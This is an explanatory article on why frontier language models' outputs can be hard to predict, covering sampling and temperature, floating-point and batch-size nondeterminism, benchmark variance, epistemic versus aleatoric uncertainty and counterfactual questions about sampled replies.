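# Predictability and determinacy of frontier AI model behaviour

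## What it means for a description to determine behaviour

The predictability of an AI model is how well someone can anticipate what it will do. Predictability matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because companies release them to very large numbers of people after testing them on a tiny fraction of the requests those people will make. Determinacy is a separate property, which depends on whether the facts about a model and its situation allow more than one outcome, regardless of whether anyone could work the outcome out.

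Suppose an evaluator (someone who tests models) sends a model a request and gets a refusal, then sends the same request the next day and gets help. The model may behave at random, or the two runs may have differed in something that the evaluator's account of them leaves out. These possibilities are easy to confuse, and telling them apart takes a few definitions and some idea of what a model is when someone uses it.

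### A language model in use

Most frontier models are language models, which take in text and produce text, often along with images or sound. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay the same between uses. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's context is the tokens it works from at a given moment: the user's message, the earlier conversation, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and any part of the reply already written.

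At each step, a language model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the context. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" may have nearly all of the probability. Software then picks one token, usually at random, adds it to the context and repeats the computation for the next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible outputs for one exact input.

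An agent is a language model joined to software that carries out its outputs as actions, such as searching the web or editing a file. The result of each action goes into the model's context before the next step. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a web page that changed overnight can lead it to take different steps today than it took yesterday.

### Complete cases and descriptions

A complete case is everything that fixes one run of a model: the weights, the exact input, the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator), and the software, hardware and server load during the run. For an agent, the input includes everything its tools send back. Server load is included because other people's requests can change the order in which a server does its arithmetic, which can change the rounding. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026)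 found conditions under which rounding errors alone make outputs diverge.

A description is the information a predictor has. It can be as little as a model's name and a task, or as much as the weights and the exact input. Most descriptions fit many complete cases. A description determines the answer to a question if the answer is the same in every complete case that fits the description.

A description can determine one aspect of a model's behaviour and leave another open. "A user wrote to the model in French" may determine that the reply will be in French, but it determines almost nothing about the wording. A description can also determine the answer to a question about behaviour without being complete, because it can omit details that don't affect the answer.

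The definition has the same form as the one philosophers of science use for whole worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a world is deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, logically entails the way things go afterwards. The entry stresses that "the way things are" has to cover a great deal. In its example, a woman notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A full inventory of the solar system one month earlier would not have fixed her decision, because the star's light had not yet reached the solar system. Server load likewise reaches a language model's run from outside the conversation, so even a perfect transcript omits it.

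### Determinism and predictability

A system is deterministic if its complete state fixes what it does next, whether or not anyone can work it out. Predictability is how well a given predictor, with given information and computing resources, can anticipate an outcome. In 1820 Pierre-Simon Laplace linked the two by imagining an intelligence that could foresee the whole future because it knew every force and position in nature. In 1982 the philosopher Karl Popper went further and defined determinism in terms of predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that, for any finite predictor inside the world, the two are "simply not logically connected at all".

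Planetary motion is one of the best-modelled problems in physics, and its equations contain no element of chance, yet it cannot be predicted accurately over very long periods. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) reports that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. Because the error multiplies by ten every ten million years, a tenfold gain in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by only another ten million years. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) gives a compatible figure, with a difference of one centimetre reaching the Earth–Sun distance after 90 to 150 million years.

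Some questions about the planets are still easy to answer. In Laskar's simulations, the orbits of the outer planets, from Jupiter to Neptune, keep almost the same shape over billions of years, while Mercury's varies a great deal. But nobody can predict where the Earth will be on its orbit on a particular date 200 million years from now.

Behaviour can also be predictable without being deterministic. If a model picked its tokens truly at random but put 99.9% of the probability on a single reply to some question, anyone could still predict its answer.

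Because predictability involves a predictor, a measure of it has to name one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the anticipation of AI performance and safety as a research field, defines unpredictability as

$$\min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,S(\hat{p}, v)\,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_b$ is a family of predictors that stay within a budget $b$ of computing power, memory or data, $v$ is the actual outcome, and $S$ is a penalty for the gap between forecast and outcome. Unpredictability is the average penalty of the best predictor that the budget allows. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same expected performance of 62.5%. In two of them, failures follow a single condition, the windingness of the road in one and fog in the other, so a simple formula in one variable predicts most of the failures. Predicting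 the failures of two more requires both variables. For the last pair, simple formulas in windingness and fog do not work at all, and a richer family of predictors might or might not find a pattern. If the family contains every computable predictor, a deterministic system has an unpredictability of zero, though finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice.

Engineers often use "deterministic" more narrowly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on variation in the outputs of language models, uses it to mean that the same prompt always produces the same response. As the paper notes, a service can fail to be deterministic in this sense even when every piece of code in the model's computation is deterministic. This is consistent with the definitions here, because the prompt is only one part of the complete case. Different responses to one prompt show only that the prompt does not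 determine the response.

### Ten wordings of one question

Suppose people ask a fully deterministic system the same yes-or-no question in ten different wordings, and nothing else varies between uses. The system always answers yes to seven of the wordings and no to the other three.

A predictor who knows only that someone asked the question, and who assumes the ten wordings are equally common, should put the chance of a yes at 70%. One who also knows the exact wording, and which answer each wording gets, can predict the answer with certainty. The system is the same in both cases, and the forecasts differ only because the predictors have different information.

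The Brier score can measure the gap. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A constant forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* does the same calculation for a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and treats 0.21 as a loss that no predictor can avoid, because the coin is random. The same forecast also scores 0.21 on the ten-wordings system, even though nothing in that system is random. If the wordings arrive in no particular order, an evaluator who sees only the answers cannot distinguish them statistically from flips of the coin, however long the record.

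A description between the two extremes may determine the answer in some cases and not in others. Suppose four of the ten wordings are polite and all four get a yes. "Someone asked politely" then determines the answer, although it leaves the wording open. "Someone asked, and not politely" leaves six wordings, three of which get a yes, so the chance of a yes is 50%. A predictor given this description has more information than one who knows only that someone asked, but is less sure of the answer, because the chance of a yes across all ten wordings is 70%. Averaged over both cases, the extra detail still improves prediction, lowering the best possible Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15.

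The 70% also depends on how often people use each wording. If half of all users chose one wording that gets a no, and the other nine wordings shared the remaining half equally, the chance of a yes would be 7/18, or about 39%, even though the system had not changed. A figure such as "the model complies 70% of the time" therefore describes a model together with a way of using it. An evaluator whose test questions use the wordings in different proportions than the public does can report the wrong figure even without miscounting.

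### Four reasons why a prediction can fail

There are four reasons why a description of a case might not let us predict a model's behaviour. The description may omit something that matters. Even the full facts of the case may not determine the outcome. The description may determine the outcome, but nobody can compute it. Or the question may be too vague to have an answer. This division is specific to this article, and each later section covers which of the four applies.

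A description can omit something that affects the model's behaviour, as when a predictor knows the question but not its wording. Benchmark scores, which average a model's results over a set of test problems, also omit such details. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that this figure gives no informed estimate for any single problem, even when one problem is obviously very easy and another very hard. The score omits the difficulty of each problem. A more detailed description can fix an omission, if one is available.

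An open outcome is much harder to establish. Two runs would have to agree on every item in the complete case, down to the seed and the load on the server, and still produce different outputs. Picking tokens with a random number generator does not by itself meet that test, because the seed fixes the picks. And anyone who does see two supposedly identical runs diverge has first to rule out a difference that they overlooked. (Some philosophers hold that a system can have real chances even if its complete state fixes everything it does, a dispute that gets a section of its own.)

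A predictor can have enough information to determine an output but too little computing power to work it out. The clearest examples come from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, gives the standard definition, which is that no test running in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) can tell the string from true randomness by more than a negligible margin. Equivalently, no such method can guess the next digit noticeably better than chance. Suppose a predictor has the program and a long stretch of its output. In general very few seeds, often just one, could have produced that stretch, so the next digit is effectively determined. A predictor with unlimited time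 could find it by trying every seed, but no real predictor has that much time. The existence of generators this strong is a conjecture, and much of cryptography rests on it.

Chaotic systems are a mixed case, because both an incomplete description and limited computation can prevent prediction. An astronomer who knows the Earth's position to within 15 metres is missing the remaining decimal places. If those were supplied, the difficulty would be carrying enough digits through the calculation. Finzi and colleagues note that observers with limited computing power can still learn useful probabilities for such systems when they cannot work out the exact state.

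A predictor who has the complete case and the necessary machines can always find out what a language model will do by running it, so a single output is seldom too hard to compute. Questions about all inputs can be much harder to answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens. The weights and software may well determine whether any of these prompts leads to a certain harmful reply, but nobody can check by trying them all.

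A question about a model's behaviour can be too vague to settle. "Will the model be helpful to this customer?" may have no definite answer even after everyone has read the transcript. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes something similar when it separates the randomness of systems and users from variation in the verdict, which can differ for the same history, especially when people do the judging. More data about the model won't settle such a question. Someone has to replace it with a more precise one, such as whether the customer asks for a refund within a week.

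### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers in statistics and machine learning usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, so further information cannot reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, for which no extra context or training data would improve on a forecast of 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information. Much of this literature deals with a model's uncertainty about the world, such as whether a chatbot has the facts to answer a question. The same definitions apply here to an outside observer's uncertainty about the model's behaviour.

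An open outcome is aleatoric in the strict sense, and an omission is epistemic as long as somebody could supply the missing detail. An answer that nobody can compute is harder to classify. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) classifies uncertainty as epistemic if more data or more computation could in principle reduce it, which would include this case. Definitions that mention only information put it in neither category.

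A vague question fits neither category. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion about a related problem, in which the user does not make clear what task the model should perform. They also discuss requests with missing details, such as asking when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. By one count they cite, such ambiguities affect 56% of the test questions in a large collection of Google queries. An outside predictor might be nearly certain which date the model will give, but the question is too vague to determine whether that date is correct.

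Which of the two labels applies also depends on what the person using them holds fixed. Zhou and colleagues list sensitivity to prompt wording among the aleatoric sources of unpredictability, along with lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. That classification would be wrong for the ten-wordings system, where knowing the exact wording removes the uncertainty. It makes more sense in their setting, where the predictors use ratings of what each task demands, because no amount of extra data would recover details of phrasing that the ratings do not record.

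A common formula shows the shift in numbers. It splits the total uncertainty about an outcome $y$, measured as entropy $H$, into two parts:

$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[H(y \mid \theta)\right] + I(y;\theta)$$

The first part, which counts as aleatoric, is the uncertainty that would remain on average after learning some unknown quantity $\theta$. The second, which counts as epistemic, is the uncertainty that learning $\theta$ would remove. For the ten equally common wordings, the total is 0.61 in natural-logarithm units. All of it is epistemic if $\theta$ is the wording, and all of it is aleatoric if $\theta$ is the overall rate of yes answers, which the predictor already has. The formula is correct and the system is deterministic in both cases.

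Kirchhof and colleagues describe further problems of this kind. Suppose that the evidence has narrowed a system down to two candidates, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining candidates disagree would call it maximal, while those who measure it by how many candidates remain would call it close to zero. Methods for estimating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also often fail to separate them, and the paper cites experiments in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. It also reports the view of Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who concluded in a 2009 work on engineering models that the labels only communicate which uncertainties a modeller means to reduce. That seems right for omissions, where much depends on what a predictor is willing to find out, but less so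 for open outcomes, because whether two identical complete cases can end differently does not depend on anyone's intentions.

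## How one output is produced and where chance enters

### From scores to a token

The last step of a language model's calculation gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. *STARK* (2025), a paper on AI agents that write code for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models), gives the usual form:

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(z_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(z_{y'}/\tau)}$$

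Here $z_y$ is the score of token $y$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0. At temperature 1 their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the tokens get 73% and 27% of the probability. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4.0 and 2.0, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. At temperature 2 they are 62% and 38%. Lowering the temperature therefore shifts probability towards the higher-scoring token. A temperature of zero would require dividing by zero, so software treats it as an instruction to take the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

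No step so far involves chance, because computing the scores from the weights and the context is arithmetic, and so is softmax. Chance enters when the software draws a token, which it does at any temperature above zero. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. The software divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains that number. In the example at temperature 1, a number below 0.73 gives the first token and any higher number gives the second.

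The number comes from a pseudorandom generator, whose seed may be the time on the computer's clock or a number the user supplies. Anyone who records the seed can generate the same numbers again, and if the probabilities are also the same, each draw will give the same token as before.

That condition matters because the seed doesn't affect the boundaries between tokens. In the example, the boundary is at 0.7311 to four decimal places. A draw of 0.7310 picks the first token, but if a tiny change in the scores moved the boundary to 0.7309, the same draw would pick the second. So a recorded seed guarantees the same reply only if everything that affects the scores, even in their last digits, also stays the same.

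### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

The same prompt often produces different replies at temperature zero, even though no token is drawn at random. The differences start with rounding in the model's arithmetic.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Without rounding, both orders would give 100.8. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, has a more extreme example, in which adding the same eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different totals.

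Language models add up thousands of numbers at a time, usually in a format that keeps few digits. The most common format, BF16, stores 7 binary digits after the leading digit, compared with 10 for FP16 and 23 for FP32.

Rounding would not make results vary between runs if the additions always happened in the same order. Thinking Machines argued that the order changes mostly for reasons other than the popular explanation, which is that a GPU has many cores working at once and adds their results in whatever order they finish. When they multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the result was identical to the last bit every time. The operations that a language model normally uses to produce text do not depend on which core finishes first.

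The order of addition changes with the batch size. A server processes many users' requests in batches because this is much faster than processing them one by one. The calculation is done by small GPU programs called kernels, each of which performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. When the batch is large, a kernel can keep every core busy by giving each one whole sums to compute. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and combines the results. Splitting a sum changes the order in which its terms are added, which can change the rounding.

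The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The same requests, batched in the same way, would produce the same outputs, so the server as a whole can be deterministic. But each user sees only their own request, so they can't fully describe the run.

The change in rounding leaves most tokens the same, because one candidate is usually far more probable than the rest. The token can change when the top candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run of the same prompt. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token however small its lead, so the two runs continued with different words.

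From then on the two runs have different contexts, and their texts diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They sent 350 requests to a Llama model with 8 billion weights one at a time, then sent the same requests again at six per second, so that the server batched them. The two replies typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. After the first difference, however, most pairs had close to zero matching tokens before they differed again.

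### A thousand identical requests

In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each reply could run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences between replies must have arisen at later tokens. Someone who had seen a few of these replies could predict the opening and the date of birth with great confidence, and the birthplace nearly as well, but would have had at most a 7.8% chance of predicting the full text exactly.

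The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For some operations, the new kernels do this by splitting the work in one fixed way. Attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, needs more care because the number of earlier tokens keeps growing. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 in one situation and into a different number of parts in another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens are always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

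With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

The change made the server slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the same approach, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduced the slowdown from about 61.5% to about 34%.

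The slowdown can still be large when only some users need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second in the ordinary mode. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. Their alternative generates text quickly with the ordinary kernels, recomputes it in blocks of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests never had to go back. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batch so that the kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. The title of *Detent* (2026) claims "near-stock speed", and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using batch-invariant kernels in both training and use with minimal loss of performance. These last two are the developers' own assessments.

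### What the deterministic modes leave out

Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt all at once or in pieces, and it may reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a stricter standard. It defines a system as deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator get scores that are identical to the last bit at every position both runs reach.

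The researchers tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another serving program, on two small models. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups passed every comparison. In the fourth, scores computed one token at a time matched scores computed for a whole text at once in only 3 of 384 cases. On Gemma 3 4B, all four set-ups had mismatches in every category of comparison. The researchers' own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved mathematically that it meets the standard, assuming that some components they did not verify, such as the compiler, work correctly.

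A mismatch in the scores may not change the text, since most mismatches are far too small to reorder the leading tokens. But the result shows that a "deterministic" label on a server applies only to particular models and conditions. Where the strict standard holds, the configuration, the prompt and the state of the generator determine the reply, so a predictor doesn't need to know the server load.

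Some differences between runs have nothing to do with the batch. In tests on Nvidia's GH200 chips, *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) found that rerunning the same calculation in the same process gave exactly the same result at only 30% of positions, even with a software setting meant to enforce determinism. This variation could have been mistaken for real indeterminacy, but the researchers traced it to one attention routine in Nvidia's cuDNN library. With that routine switched off, every rerun matched, with no loss of speed.

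*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that the output of image generators also depends on the batch, even when the seed is fixed, and that nobody appears to have evaluated a batch-invariant fix for these models.

### How far benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues tested whether rounding changes models' scores as well as the phrasing of their replies. They ran four models under twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. The models always used greedy decoding, so a user would have expected each model to give identical results in every set-up. The table gives the standard deviation across the twelve set-ups of scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics.

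| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Reply length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their scores and reply lengths vary far more than those of the other two. One obvious reason is that their replies are longer. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 1,000-token reply would be unchanged 37% of the time, and a 20,000-token reply almost never. Yuan and colleagues also found that the gap between the top two tokens is often very small in reasoning models. The comparison is imperfect, though, because they allowed the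 reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens per reply and the others only 2,048.

The spread in scores also depends on the size of the test. AIME has 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, and a spread of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's spread was 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its replies diverged somewhere. Comparing two models from a single greedy run each is therefore much less reliable on AIME than on a large test.

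Averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation between set-ups. With random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and 16 attempts per problem, the first model's average AIME score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. With 64 attempts, this fell to 0.4, while the standard deviation in FP32 was higher, at 0.7. Greater precision should not add noise, so most of the spread remaining at 64 attempts probably came from random sampling. Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging many sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. Because FP32 needs about twice the memory and time, they also propose storing the weights in BF16 and doing the arithmetic in FP32, which kept divergence below 3.4% of replies.

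Changing only the number format can change a model's output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware. Repeated runs within one format were identical, but between formats 49% to 100% of the replies differed, depending on the model and the test. A model with 1.1 billion weights gave different replies in the two formats to 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59 cases, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 at the step the researchers measured.

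In their tests on programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B wrote exactly the same program in both number formats for only 26.2% of tasks, but when the researchers ran the programs, the verdict (pass or fail) was the same for 97.6%. A description that omits the number format is therefore nearly enough to predict whether the program will work, but usually not enough to predict its exact text. The format affected correctness more often in mathematics, where the same model's final answer changed between right and wrong on 19% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

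It is unclear how well these figures apply to frontier models. Both studies measured scores on models with at most 8 billion weights. The Feynman experiment shows that the outputs of much larger models also diverge, but it compared texts that had no right answers to score.

### What a model's name leaves out

Researchers who test a commercial model usually know its name, their own prompt and the settings they requested, but those settings may not be in force. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every call. The setting had no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models, which the study accessed through the intermediary service OpenRouter, and it produced no error. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model states that such settings "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect". Anyone who assumed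 the temperature was zero would have attributed variation from ordinary sampling to randomness in the model that remains even at temperature zero.

The name also leaves much else unspecified. A company can replace the weights while keeping the name. It can route requests among several models, for example by sending easy ones to a cheaper model. It can add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message that the user normally cannot see. When the weights are public, many hosts can offer the same model under the same name, each with its own hardware, software and number format. Du and colleagues point out that even a single host may run one copy of a model in BF16 and another in FP16 because of a library default.

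Suppose a service sends half of its requests to a model that complies with some instruction 90% of the time, and half to one that complies 50% of the time. A tester who sends 1,000 requests will see a compliance rate of about 70%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The estimate is sound as long as the routing stays the same. If the company then retires the first model, the rate drops to 50%, about fourteen standard errors below the estimate. The standard error measured only sampling variation, so sending more requests before the change would have reduced it without improving the forecast.

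In all these cases, an outside predictor lacks facts that somebody at the company could supply. These gaps can make prediction harder than rounding does, because rounding differences tend to average out over many runs, whereas new weights or a new system prompt can shift the whole output distribution at once. A dated version name, a published system prompt and a log of the settings used would remove much of the problem.

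### Is rounding noise true indeterminism?

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that today's large models are intrinsically indeterministic because floating-point results depend on the order of operations, parallel hardware executes operations in an arbitrary order, and deep networks amplify tiny differences chaotically. Because nobody can repeat a run exactly, they compare it to the life of a mortal creature. They suggest that this unrepeatability may help explain the models' abilities and could bring the models closer to genuine understanding.

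The first and third causes do not create any indeterminism. Rounding gives the same result whenever the order is the same, and amplification can only enlarge a difference that already exists. The argument therefore depends on the second cause, the arbitrary order of execution, and evidence from Thinking Machines undermines it. In ordinary text generation, the order depends on the batch size. After the company's engineers removed that dependence by rewriting a few kernels, a model with 235 billion weights produced the same 1,000 tokens 1,000 times in a row. If the indeterminism were intrinsic, this change should not have removed it.

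Karelin and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that deterministic methods exist, but note that these are usually slower and suggest that complete determinism may not be practical for the most advanced models. That was a reasonable guess, and most services still don't use these methods. But DeepSeek describes batch-invariant kernels for its own large model, and the slowdown from deterministic methods has generally shrunk, both of which count against the guess. Even if the slowdown had stayed large, it would show only that companies choose not to control the order in which their systems add numbers.

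Karelin and colleagues' paper also contains a test that works against their conclusion. A system's randomness must be constructive to count as lifelike, and it fails this test if removing it doesn't affect the system's behaviour. Du and colleagues provide some evidence that bears on this. When they recomputed near-tied tokens at higher precision, the BF16 and FP16 versions agreed more often, and neither of the two models tested solved a smaller share of programming tasks. This is a narrow check on small models, and it doesn't test understanding. But Karelin and colleagues' own evidence for a benefit is weak. It is mainly that indeterminism and better performance arrived at about the same time, and model size, data and training methods changed over the same years.

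Their view can be defended in a more modest form. A user of an ordinary service really cannot repeat a run, because that would require bringing back the same crowd of other users. The arrival of those users might even depend on events that physics leaves open. In that case, though, the openness lies in the traffic, which reaches the model as an input. (Whether behaviour can be chancy at a coarser level of description even when every detail is fixed is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

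### What would the model have said to a different prompt?

Suppose a model answered yes to prompt A, and an investigator wants to know what it would have answered to prompt B on that occasion. If the model is deterministic, the investigator can run B. If the model samples its answers, researchers disagree about what the question means.

In separate 2025 papers, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues treat a sampling model as a deterministic mechanism plus noise. They use the Gumbel-max trick, which divides each token's score by the temperature, adds a random number, and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the standard Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. The researchers store the random numbers, change the prompt, and run the model again with the same numbers. The new output is meant to be what the model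 would have produced from the changed prompt if the random numbers had been the same.

Beckers objects that the output distribution does not determine what "the same luck" means. Suppose a model answers yes to prompt A 30% of the time and to prompt B 60% of the time. One program could produce these rates by drawing a number between 0 and 1, then answering yes to A if the number is below 0.3 and yes to B if it is below 0.6. Another could use the same rule for A but answer yes to B if the number is 0.4 or higher. No test of the answers to each prompt separately could distinguish the programs. Yet if the model has just answered yes to A, the number was below 0.3, and with that same number the first program would certainly have answered yes to B and the second no.

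One could answer the question literally by checking the model's actual random number generator and its seed. Beckers finds this unhelpful because, if the seed comes from the clock, what the model would have said to B can differ completely between Tuesday and Wednesday, and hardly anyone who asks the question cares about that difference. The Gumbel-max method isn't literal either, because it replaces the model's own sampler with a new one.

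He proposes to treat the draw as a basic chance event with no hidden mechanism behind it. In his formal framework it then follows that

$$P^*(y^* \mid y, x, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

The left side is the probability that the model would have answered $y^*$ to prompt $x^*$, given that it actually answered $y$ to prompt $x$. The right side is the ordinary probability of $y^*$ given $x^*$. The actual answer doesn't affect this probability because every token depends on the whole prompt, so with a different prompt, each draw would have come from a distribution that the actual run never used. In the example, the chance of a yes to B is 60% whatever the model said to A. An investigator can estimate this chance just by sending B to the model several times, even for a commercial model whose sampler is secret.

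The two approaches can disagree sharply. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with all numbers equally likely under both prompts, and it picks 1 under the first. The Gumbel-max method has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the answer can change only to one whose probability grew by a larger factor than that of the actual answer. No number meets that condition here, so the model would certainly have picked 1 under the second prompt too. Under Beckers's approach, all 1,000 numbers remain equally likely. He accepts that stability is useful for some purposes and shows how to add it to his framework as an optional restriction. He also gives a case in which the Gumbel-max method shifts the probabilities from 40% and 60% to 35% and 65%, although stability does not require any shift.

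Beckers seems right about most of the questions that evaluators ask. Whether a rude prompt made a refusal more likely is a question about the model's tendencies, and the output distributions for the two prompts fully answer it. In practice the evaluator has to estimate those distributions, so an answer to A can still be useful evidence about a similar prompt B. An engineer replaying a particular incident may want the literal version. Beckers considers this impractical because a language model keeps no record of its sampling, but a server could keep one, and the engine that Qin and colleagues built already gives every request an explicit generator state. Such a replay has a definite answer, but that answer would depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the tokens on the line from 0 to 1, so it does little to explain why the incident happened.

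Regardless of this dispute, evaluators can use shared noise to make comparisons with fewer runs. If an evaluator estimates the 30-point difference between A and B from independent runs, the variance for each pair of runs is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.45. If both runs use the same random number and the first program's rule, the answers differ only when the number falls between 0.3 and 0.6. The variance drops to 0.21, so the evaluator needs fewer than half as many runs for the same precision. Under the second program's rule, sharing the number would raise the variance to 0.81. The difference in rates is 30 points under either rule, so the evaluator can choose the one that requires fewer runs.

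## How answers vary across repeated runs and rewordings

If an evaluator asks a model the same question many times in several wordings, some of the answers will usually be right and others wrong. Knowing the wording may explain part of this variation. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, shows how large that part is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D]\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D)\right]$$

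Here $Y$ is 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the predictor's description of the run, such as the wording. The first term on the right measures how much the success rate varies between descriptions, and learning $D$ removes it. The second term is the average variation that remains among runs with the same description.

Suppose people use three wordings equally often, and the model succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on them. The overall success rate is 0.5. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the total variance is 0.25. The three success rates differ from the average by 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so the variance between wordings is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3 = 0.107. The variances within the wordings are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.143. Knowing which wording was used therefore removes 43% of the variance.

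The figures 0.25 and 0.143 are also the best possible Brier scores for a forecaster who doesn't know the wording and for one who does, respectively. The remaining 57% of the variance isn't necessarily due to chance, because recording the rest of the complete case, including the random seed, could move all of it into the first term.

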